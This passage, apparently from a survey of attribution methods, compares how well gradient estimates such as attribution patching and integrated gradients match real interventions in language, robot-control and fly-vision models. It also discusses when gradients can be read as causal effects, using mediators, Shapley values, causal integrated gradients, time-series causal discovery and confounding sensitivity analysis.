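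In Zhang and Wang's tests on Pythia-410M, AtP* reduced the median error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, and the second-order correction reduced it to 1.0%. However, Zhang and Wang wrote their own version of AtP*, and they describe its GradDrop step as suppressing gradients where a component's "activation region" changes, whereas the original procedure blocks gradients through one layer at a time. The comparison may therefore not be entirely fair to AtP*.

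### Moving one component or all of them

Integrated gradients can handle flat regions, but averaging along a separate path for every component takes a lot of computation. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so ten points per head require 10,240 backward passes for each prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that this would take about 25 days per task on one graphics processor.

A version that needs less compute moves all the activations together from their values in one run to their values in the other, so ten points require only ten passes. EAP-IG is based on this idea and combines integrated gradients with edge attribution patching (EAP), a form of attribution patching that scores the connections between components.

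But as with integrated gradients for inputs, each component's score then includes a share of its interactions with the others. In the example u·v, where both activations go from 1 to 3, u gets a score of 4. Patching u alone changes the output by only 2, which the plain gradient gives exactly.

A fast version of the second-order correction has the same problem. Zhang and Wang describe computing one Hessian-vector product for all components together, then reading off each component's part. In the example, this adds ½ × 2 × 2 = 2 to the estimate for u, bringing it to 4 again, because the product includes the interaction between u and v. The correction for u alone is correctly zero.

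Joint effects matter when researchers want a circuit, a small set of components that reproduces the behaviour on its own. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) compares circuits of about 250 connections for subject-verb agreement, such as choosing between "is" and "are". The plain EAP circuit overlapped more with the activation patching circuit than the EAP-IG circuit did. Yet the EAP circuit reproduced the model's behaviour poorly, while the other two did well, probably because EAP missed a single crucial connection from the inputs to the first layer of neurons. In the name task, an EAP circuit could contain 90% of the components researchers had found by hand and still reproduce none of the behaviour.

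Joint paths are not always better for finding circuits. On the circuit-finding benchmark MIB, Zhang and Wang compared EAP-IG, which uses a joint path, with a multi-step correction that treats each connection separately. The separate corrections did better on both of the benchmark's measures in five of six settings. The exception was Gemma-2-2B on the name task, where EAP-IG recovered much more of the model's performance.

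Even a real intervention can be misleading when researchers patch only part of an activation. The gradient estimate is a dot product, so the estimates for perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the estimate for the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole if the other parts move the output the opposite way. Using film reviews and Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a method to find one direction in the model's final state that would switch its answer to "terrible". Copying just that direction from another run moved the output three times as far as copying the entire state. To first order, the rest of the state must have moved the output the opposite way by twice the whole effect. They find that these larger effects come largely from training methods that reward a bigger effect, so a bigger effect is not by itself stronger evidence that a direction represents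 the concept.

### Robots and flies

Gradients can fail almost completely in robot-control models. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They altered the instructions, for example by changing "left" to "right" or deleting the text. They then copied activations from runs with the original instruction into runs with the altered one, and measured how much this changed the error in the predicted movement.

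| Model | Correlation of gradient estimates with interventions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |

Neither correlation for π0.5 is statistically significant. The worst failures came from reversed directions. In four of the layers, the gradient estimates were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the interventions had effects between −0.05 and −0.35, so the estimates had the wrong sign and the wrong size. Even without the reversed directions, the correlation was only 0.097, although the rank correlation rose to 0.251.

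Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that nonlinear responses build up in the layers between the patch and the output. Gradients may also do worse for coarse components, such as the attention output of an entire layer, which they patched. The size of the component cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the estimates were good when they did the same in GR00T N1.7. The two models also process instructions differently, and the experiment doesn't show which difference matters. Checking some estimates with real interventions is therefore a sensible first step when using gradients on a new model.

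In another test, gradients seemed to fail because they measured a different quantity. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) used flyvis, a model of fruit fly motion vision whose wiring follows a map of the fly's brain. The model has 604 types of connection, few enough to intervene on every one. The experiment covered ten trained versions of the model and two responses to moving gratings.

An intervention on a connection replaces the signal it carries with another value. Dhawan used zero, the connection's average signal in other films, or its signal during a different response. The estimated effect is the gradient multiplied by the resulting change in the signal. For example, suppose the gradient is 2 for two connections. The first carries a signal of 10 with an average of 9, and the second carries 3 with an average of −3. Setting the signals to zero gives estimates of −20 and −6, so the first connection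 looks more important. Replacing them with their averages gives −2 and −12, which reverses the order.

When the interventions replaced a signal with its average, gradient estimates designed for that replacement had a rank correlation of 0.872 with the interventions' effects. Estimates designed for setting the signal to zero had a rank correlation of only 0.126. The mismatch mattered less for finding the most important connections. Of the 20 connections with the largest true effects, the matching estimates placed about 13 in their top 20, and the mismatched ones placed about 10.

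Integrated gradients did worse than a single gradient here, even with the right replacement value. Their rank correlations were 0.565 and 0.385 for the two responses, compared with 0.884 and 0.860 for the single gradient. The integration path changed all 604 connections together, while each intervention changed only one.

The single effects did not identify a small circuit either. Dhawan ranked the connections by importance, set all but the top ones to zero, and checked whether the model still responded correctly to at least six of eight films. Even when the ranking used the true effects, passing this test typically required keeping 320 of the 604 connections.

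### Models above 9 billion parameters

AtP* was tested on models with up to 12 billion parameters. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), two of whom developed the second-order correction, tested larger models in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. They patched every neuron in three layers of Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, on name, fact and subject-verb prompts. They measured the error for each layer by dividing the sum of its neurons' absolute errors by the sum of their absolute true effects.

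Plain attribution patching had an average error below 2% in four of the six combinations of model and task. In the other two, replacing the 16 largest estimates in each layer with exact measurements brought the error below 2%. Getting below 1% sometimes took many more exact measurements. For Qwen3-32B on facts, it took 6,736 out of 25,600 neurons per layer.

These errors are much smaller than those in the earlier table. On factual prompts, Gemma-2-9B had an error of about 1.8% in this study and 60.8% in the earlier one, so model size does not explain the difference. The new study counts all of the thousands of neurons it covers, each with a small effect, while the earlier one counted only the five most important components. The new study also scores the output by the difference between two logits, the network's raw scores for possible next words. The earlier study used a log-probability,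 which adds another nonlinear step. The results therefore suggest that gradients can work well for neurons in larger models, but they provide little evidence about the most important attention heads in those models.

Many of the errors on a prompt have the same sign, which allows a simple correction. Zhang and colleagues measured the true effects of 64 neurons with large, medium and small estimates, and added the median error for these neurons to every estimate they had not checked. They used another 192 measurements to check the neurons with the largest estimates. On Qwen3-32B, the average error was 14% to 18% lower than if they had used the same computing time only to check the largest estimates.

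Errors also recur from prompt to prompt, so averaging over more prompts doesn't remove them. For attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, Zhang and colleagues learned each head's typical error from 50 groups of prompts and used it to correct the estimate of the head's average effect on 100 new groups. On factual prompts, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79%. But for Qwen2.5-7B on the name task, it raised the error by 52%. A likely reason is that they had measured heads mainly on prompts where the gradient estimate was large, and the errors on those prompts were not typical of the rest.

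## Can a model's gradient be read as a causal effect in the world?

To test whether patients respond to treatment as a network's output does, someone has to change their treatment, which is often slow, expensive or risky. A network can be trained on existing records instead, but its gradients may not match the effects in the world. In the kidney stone example, a network without data on stone size predicts better outcomes for the worse treatment. Gradients can also be misleading when no common cause is missing and the predictions are as accurate as possible.

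### Accurate predictions, wrong effects

Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure, which in turn lowers the risk of a stroke. Let x₁ be the dose, x₂ the fall in blood pressure and y the reduction in risk, in made-up units:

- x₁ := N₁
- x₂ := 2x₁ + N₂
- y := 3x₂ + N₃

Raising the dose by 1 increases y by 2 × 3 = 6. But the best prediction of y from both inputs is 3x₂, because the dose adds no information once the network has the blood pressure, so the gradient for the dose is always zero. Changing the dose input in every record and averaging the outputs also gives an effect of zero, because the blood pressure input stays the same. Zero is the correct direct effect of the dose, but a doctor who mistook it for the total effect would conclude that the drug does not work.

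Training the network without x₂, which statisticians call a mediator, would give the right slope of 6. In the kidney stone example, by contrast, the mistake was leaving out stone size. Whether to include an input depends on whether it causes the treatment or results from it, and predictive accuracy doesn't show which.

An input can also have a large gradient and no effect on the outcome. Suppose y is a patient's temperature, x₁ = y + d is the reading of a faulty thermometer, and x₂ = d is a separate measurement of the thermometer's error. The model x₁ − x₂ predicts the temperature perfectly. Its gradients are 1 and −1, but changing either measurement would not change the patient's temperature. If the error is unrelated to the temperature, x₂ does not correlate with y. Its gradient is −1 only because subtracting x₂ removes the error from x₁, which is why statisticians call such an input a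 suppressor.

A nearly straight function can have an erratic gradient, and making a model's predictions more accurate does not always make its gradient more accurate. Suppose the true relationship is y = 2x and the trained model is f(x) = 2x + e·sin(x/e²), where e is a small positive number. The predictions are off by at most e, but the slope is off by up to 1/e, so the maximum slope error grows as e shrinks and the predictions improve.

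Finite changes are safer here because the model's estimate of the effect of raising x by 1 is off by at most 2e. Averaging the slopes also helps, but it can take a lot of data. If x has a standard normal distribution, the average slope over the whole population is off by less than 0.8e. When e = 0.01, however, the errors of the individual slopes have a standard deviation of about 71, so an average over 1,000 records would typically be off by about 2.

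### True to the model or true to the data?

Researchers disagree about how to score inputs that depend on one another. The disagreement is clearest for Shapley values, because computing them means adding inputs one at a time and choosing values for those still missing. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes two options. The interventional option gives the missing inputs their usual distribution, as m(a) does. People call it "true to the model" because only inputs the model uses get a score. The observational option gives the missing inputs the distribution they have among cases that share the values already added. Its supporters call it "true to the data" because it respects the correlations between inputs. Sarpong and Commey warn that the two options can be expected to agree only if the inputs are independent.

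Janzing and colleagues favour the interventional option because they regard the inputs as separate causes of the output. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right choice depends on the application.

Suppose a model outputs x₂, and x₁ equals x₂ in every record, with a mean of 0. For the input (1, 1), the interventional scores are 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, while the observational scores are ½ each. Someone auditing a bank's model for its use of gender needs the interventional scores. But someone who wants to know what would change x₂ in the world can't rely on either set. The observational scores are ½ each whether x₁ causes x₂, x₂ causes x₁, or a hidden variable causes both.

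*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) therefore replaces conditioning with interventions in an assumed causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. If x₁ causes x₂, the scores in this example are still ½ each. If a hidden variable causes both, they are 0 and 1, the same as the interventional scores. A causal reading thus requires knowing where the correlations come from as well as accounting for them.

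### Direct and indirect effects

If the causal graph of the inputs is known, one can separate the effect that the gradient leaves out. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of predicting income from socioeconomic status, education and job role. Status influences education and job role, education influences job role, and all three influence income.

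Let Z(s) be the values that education and job role would take if someone set status to s. For a change in status from s* to s, the two effects on the network's output f are:

- **direct effect:** E[f(s, Z(s*))] − E[f(s*, Z(s*))]
- **indirect effect:** E[f(s*, Z(s))] − E[f(s*, Z(s*))]

The direct effect is the change in predicted income when status changes but education and job role stay fixed. The indirect effect is the change when status stays fixed but education and job role shift as they would under the new status. Leaving out job role, suppose predicted income is status + 3 × education, and education is 2 × status plus noise. Raising status by 1 then has a direct effect of 1 and an indirect effect of 3 × 2 = 6. The gradient for status is 1, which equals the direct effect.

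Reddy and colleagues describe the total effect as the sum of the direct and indirect effects, but this can fail when an input interacts with a variable it affects. If the model multiplies status by education, and education always equals status, raising status from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1. Yet the direct and indirect effects are both zero, because changing only one of the two variables leaves the output at 0.

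The distinction between direct and total effects matters for fairness. Reddy and colleagues argue that status should not affect income directly, though it may do so indirectly through education and job role. The gradient is therefore a better fairness check than the total effect, which could be large even in a fair network.

An ordinary network has no links between its inputs, so it cannot represent indirect effects. Reddy and colleagues add connections within the input layer that follow the known graph, such as one from status to education. Each round of training has two phases. In the first, the added connections stay fixed while the rest of the network learns from the actual inputs. In the second, the network computes education and job role from their causes and trains all its connections, with a penalty for the squared difference between computed and actual values. After training, one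 can change status and let the network recompute the inputs that depend on it. Reddy and colleagues report that the effects learned this way are closer to the true effects than those from existing methods. The method also works with only part of the graph, but it assumes no hidden common causes.

### Integrated gradients along a causal graph

Michiels and colleagues start from a network that is already trained. Their causal integrated gradients (CIG) redistribute the scores of ordinary integrated gradients (IG) among the inputs. First, they train a separate model sⱼ that predicts each input xⱼ from its direct causes. The part it cannot predict is the residual hⱼ. With F as the network's output and x′ as the baseline, the score of input i is

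Rᵢ = ∫ ∂F/∂xᵢ · dhᵢ/dα dα + Σⱼ ∫ ∂F/∂xⱼ · ∂sⱼ/∂xᵢ · (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) dα,

where α goes from 0 to 1 and the sum covers the inputs j that i directly causes. The first term is the direct part, from the variation in xᵢ that its own causes don't explain. The second is the indirect part, from the variation that xᵢ produces in other inputs.

In the blood pressure example, the network computes 3x₂. For a patient with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2.5, and a baseline of (0, 0), IG gives the dose a score of 0 and blood pressure a score of 7.5. The dose accounts for 2 of the 2.5 units of x₂, so CIG gives it a score of 3 × 2 = 6, which is the dose's total effect. Blood pressure gets a score of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 for the remaining 0.5 units. CIG evaluates the network's gradients at the same points on the straight line as IG, and its scores still add up to the change in output.

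This basic formula passes scores up the graph by only one link. If x₁ causes x₂, x₂ causes x₃, and the network uses only x₃, then x₁ gets none of the score. The researchers also tested an extended version that covers two links.

Keeping the sum fixed has a cost, because the effects of inputs that cause one another need not add up to the change in output. Michiels and colleagues discuss a network with two equally important inputs, in which x₁ fully determines x₂. With F = x₁ + x₂, x₂ := x₁ and a change from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the scores are:

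| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Observational Shapley values | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Causal Shapley values | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| CIG | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Effect of intervening on one input | 2 | 1 | 3 |

CIG's score for x₁ is correct. Michiels and colleagues also consider its score of 0 for x₂ correct, because x₂ adds nothing beyond what x₁ explains. But setting x₂ to 1 while holding x₁ at 0 would raise the output by 1. They acknowledge that CIG may give too little weight to inputs in the middle of a causal chain.

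### How well does the correction work?

In a first test, Michiels and colleagues generated random causal graphs with 100 to 1,000 inputs. The target was a weighted sum of a fifth of the inputs, plus noise, and they trained a linear model to predict it. For each case and each input, they computed how much the model's output would change if the input moved from its baseline to its actual value and the inputs downstream of it changed in response.

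For inputs without causes of their own, CIG's ranking almost perfectly matched the ranking by these effects. Causal Shapley values came close but took hours instead of minutes, while IG and observational Shapley values did much worse. CIG also did best across all inputs. The test favoured CIG by giving it the true equations linking the inputs, but it did nearly as well when it had to learn them from data.

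The second test used simulated gene activity in 10,000 developing cells. A core group of transcription factors, proteins that regulate genes, drove the development. The researchers trained a network on more than 2,000 genes to predict how far each cell had developed. CIG scored 97.8 at finding the core factors, the highest of any method tested, on a scale where 0 is a random ranking and 100 is a perfect one.

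CIG found the right factors for each of six stages of development. The graph was the same for every cell, so it can't explain this result on its own. DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values, found the right factors for two stages, and IG found them for none.

The researchers also damaged the part of the graph that links the core factors and measured the score again:

| Share of links affected | 25% | 50% | 75% |
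|---|---|---|---|
| False links added | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |
| True links removed | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
| True links reversed | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |

Wrong directions do the most harm. False links hardly matter, probably because the model that predicts inputs from their causes learns to ignore them.

The third test used real immune cells, some of which had been exposed to interferon-β, a signalling protein. A network predicted each cell's exposure from 6,941 genes. Nobody knows the true graph, so CIG used regulatory links from a database. It ranked the transcription factors that respond to interferon higher than the other methods did, with an enrichment score two to three times as large. But only 34% to 52% of its top ten genes differed significantly in activity between exposed and unexposed cells, compared with 94% to 100% for DeepSHAP and IG.

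Michiels and colleagues explain this by noting that regulators rarely change much themselves. That is plausible, but CIG moves scores towards regulators by design, and the study did not switch any regulators off to test the effect. The researchers recommend such experiments before drawing biological conclusions.

The inputs may also be effects of what the network predicts, like the thermometer reading, and no graph of the inputs can fix this. Interferon changes the activity of genes, for example, but changing a gene's activity does not alter whether a researcher added interferon to the cell. CIG corrects for the links between inputs, but it relies on the network for the link from inputs to output. Its scores are therefore effects on the prediction, and they are effects on the real outcome only if the inputs cause that outcome and the network has learned how.

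Hidden causes are another weakness. If a hidden variable influences both x₁ and x₂, the model that predicts x₂ from x₁ will learn a biased slope, as the textbook regression did when it estimated 1.29 instead of 2. Michiels and colleagues tested a simpler case by removing one of an input's two causes from the graph. This raised the median error in the indirect effects from 29% to between 74% and 79%. Part of this error is unavoidable, because the method can't pass a score to a cause missing from the graph.

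### Predicting time series

Reading gradients as causal effects is easier to justify when a model predicts the future from the past, because the output comes later and so can't have caused the inputs. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, use this ordering to recover causal graphs from models that forecast several time series at once.

Take series i and j, and let p be the probability density of the next value of i, given the past of all series. They define

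H = E[(∂ log p(xᵢ,ₜ | past) / ∂xⱼ,ₜ₋ₗ)²],

which measures how strongly this density responds to the value of j from l steps earlier. They prove that this earlier value is a direct cause exactly when H is greater than zero. If the noise is normal with constant variance σ², H is the mean squared gradient of the best prediction, divided by σ². The main assumptions are:

- Hidden processes do not create a link between a series and past values that don't cause it.
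- Nothing has an effect within a single time step.
- The window of past values is long enough to include every direct cause.
- Causal influences do not cancel exactly, which would hide a link.

The proof also requires that the past values can vary independently enough, which rules out exact duplicates such as the tax and income inputs in the loan example.

Mediation is not a problem here because the aim is to find direct links. If x₁ influences x₂ one step later, and x₂ influences y one step after that, the gradient of y with respect to the older value of x₁ is zero, but the recovered graph still contains both links. The theorem establishes only whether a link exists, not the size of its effect. It also applies to the true distribution, so a trained network that forecasts accurately but has inaccurate gradients could still give the wrong graph.

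In practice, Wang and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They replaced the squared gradient with an attribution method similar to gradient times input, averaged its absolute values and kept the highest-scoring candidate causes for each series. They simulated systems of 10 to 50 series in which each value had three direct causes on average. The transformers roughly matched or beat specialised methods at recovering these links, most clearly beating them when there were many series or long delays. For simple linear systems, older methods could do well with less data.

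Hidden variables were again a weakness. As the researchers added more of them, the transformers found more false links. Refining the transformer's graph with a statistical method designed for hidden variables made it much more accurate.

Wang and colleagues also raised each input by one standard deviation and measured the average change in the forecast. The attributions correlated strongly with these changes, especially in linear systems. But the researchers changed the transformer's inputs, not the simulated system, so this result shows only that the attributions describe the transformer well. The match between the recovered links and those in the simulator is better evidence about causes.

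### Estimating average derivatives from data

Statisticians who want the average derivative effect of a real treatment do more than fit a model, differentiate it and average the derivatives. Hines, Diaz-Ordaz and Vansteelandt (2024) explain in *Optimally weighted average derivative effects* that learning algorithms balance bias against variance to make predictions accurate, and that this balance can be wrong for estimating the average slope. Decision trees are an extreme case because they are flat between their splits, so their derivative there is zero.

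The standard correction uses the density of doses among similar people, f(a | z). Integration by parts turns the average slope of the mean outcome μ(a, z) into an average without any slope of μ:

E[μ′(A, Z)] = E[r(A, Z)·Y], where r = −f′(a | z)/f(a | z).

If the doses follow a standard normal distribution for every kind of person, r is the dose a. For an outcome Y = 2A, the right-hand side is then E[2A²] = 2, the correct slope. The formula for SmoothGrad as a regression on noise uses the same step.

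With a fitted model μ̂, the usual estimate combines both sides by averaging

μ̂′ + r·(Y − μ̂)

over the records. If r is known and μ̂ is smooth, this is right on average even when μ̂ is a bad model, because the second term corrects the first. The correction does not rescue an accurate decision tree, though. Its slope is zero and its prediction errors are mostly noise, so the estimate stays near zero. Zhang, who uses trees to predict the outcome, therefore smooths their predictions before differentiating.

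Weighted averages of the slopes, E[w·μ′], can avoid the need to estimate r. One version from Hines and colleagues takes three steps:

1. Predict each person's dose and outcome from their other traits.
2. Subtract the predictions from the actual dose and outcome to get two residuals.
3. Multiply the two residuals for each person, add up the products, and divide by the sum of the squared dose residuals.

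If the noise in the outcome has constant variance, the weighted average can be estimated at least as precisely as any other average of this kind, but it gives more weight to groups whose doses vary more. In the researchers' simulation, the ordinary average derivative effect is 0.5, but the weighted version is 0.36 because doses vary most where the effect tends to be smaller. The researchers accept that critics might call this "moving the goalposts", and they recommend the weighted version mainly for small or noisy data sets and for exploratory work in which nobody is planning a specific intervention.

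The rescaled difference in average outcomes between people above and below a dose threshold is also a weighted average of slopes. Researchers who split doses into "high" and "low" are therefore choosing weights, usually without knowing what they are.

### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

None of these corrections deals with a common cause that is missing from the data. In Zhang's simulations, 95% confidence intervals that ignored such a cause contained the true effect as little as 2% of the time.

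Zhang therefore asks how strongly a hidden trait would have to influence the dose to explain away an estimated effect. Among people with the same measured traits, knowing the hidden trait might change how likely dose a is relative to dose a′. The analysis assumes that it changes this ratio by a factor of at most exp(γ·|a − a′|), so γ = 0 means that the hidden trait has no influence on the dose.

This assumption limits the change in r to γ in either direction. The worst case is a hidden trait that shifts r by +γ for everyone whose outcome is above the median for similar people, and by −γ for everyone below it. For a continuous outcome, the average derivative effect must then lie within

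estimate ± γ·E|Y − M|,

where M is that median. The range is wider when outcomes vary more among similar people, because a hidden trait could then explain more of the variation.

One application uses data on 5,219 young Americans to estimate how their parents' income affects whether they go to college. Adjusting for race, gender, parents' education and wealth, Zhang estimates an average derivative effect of 0.108 per unit of log income, so ten per cent more income would raise the chance of college by about one percentage point. The 95% confidence interval reaches zero at γ = 0.222, which means that a hidden trait could make the result statistically insignificant if it changed the relative likelihood of two incomes, one twice the other, by 17%. The range for the estimate itself reaches zero at γ = 0.323, where a hidden trait that changed this relative likelihood by 25% could account for the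 whole effect.

A second application estimates how petrol prices affect consumption in 5,001 Canadian households. A 1% higher price reduces consumption by an estimated 0.28% with one regression method and 0.16% with another. The ranges for these estimates reach zero at γ = 0.92 and γ = 0.53, respectively, so the result depends on the choice of regression method as well as on hidden causes.

The analysis is cautious because it lets the hidden trait affect the outcome as strongly as the data allow. But the true value of γ can't be determined from the data. For the college example, Zhang suggests innate ability and where the family lives as possible hidden causes, and readers have to judge whether these could be strong enough.
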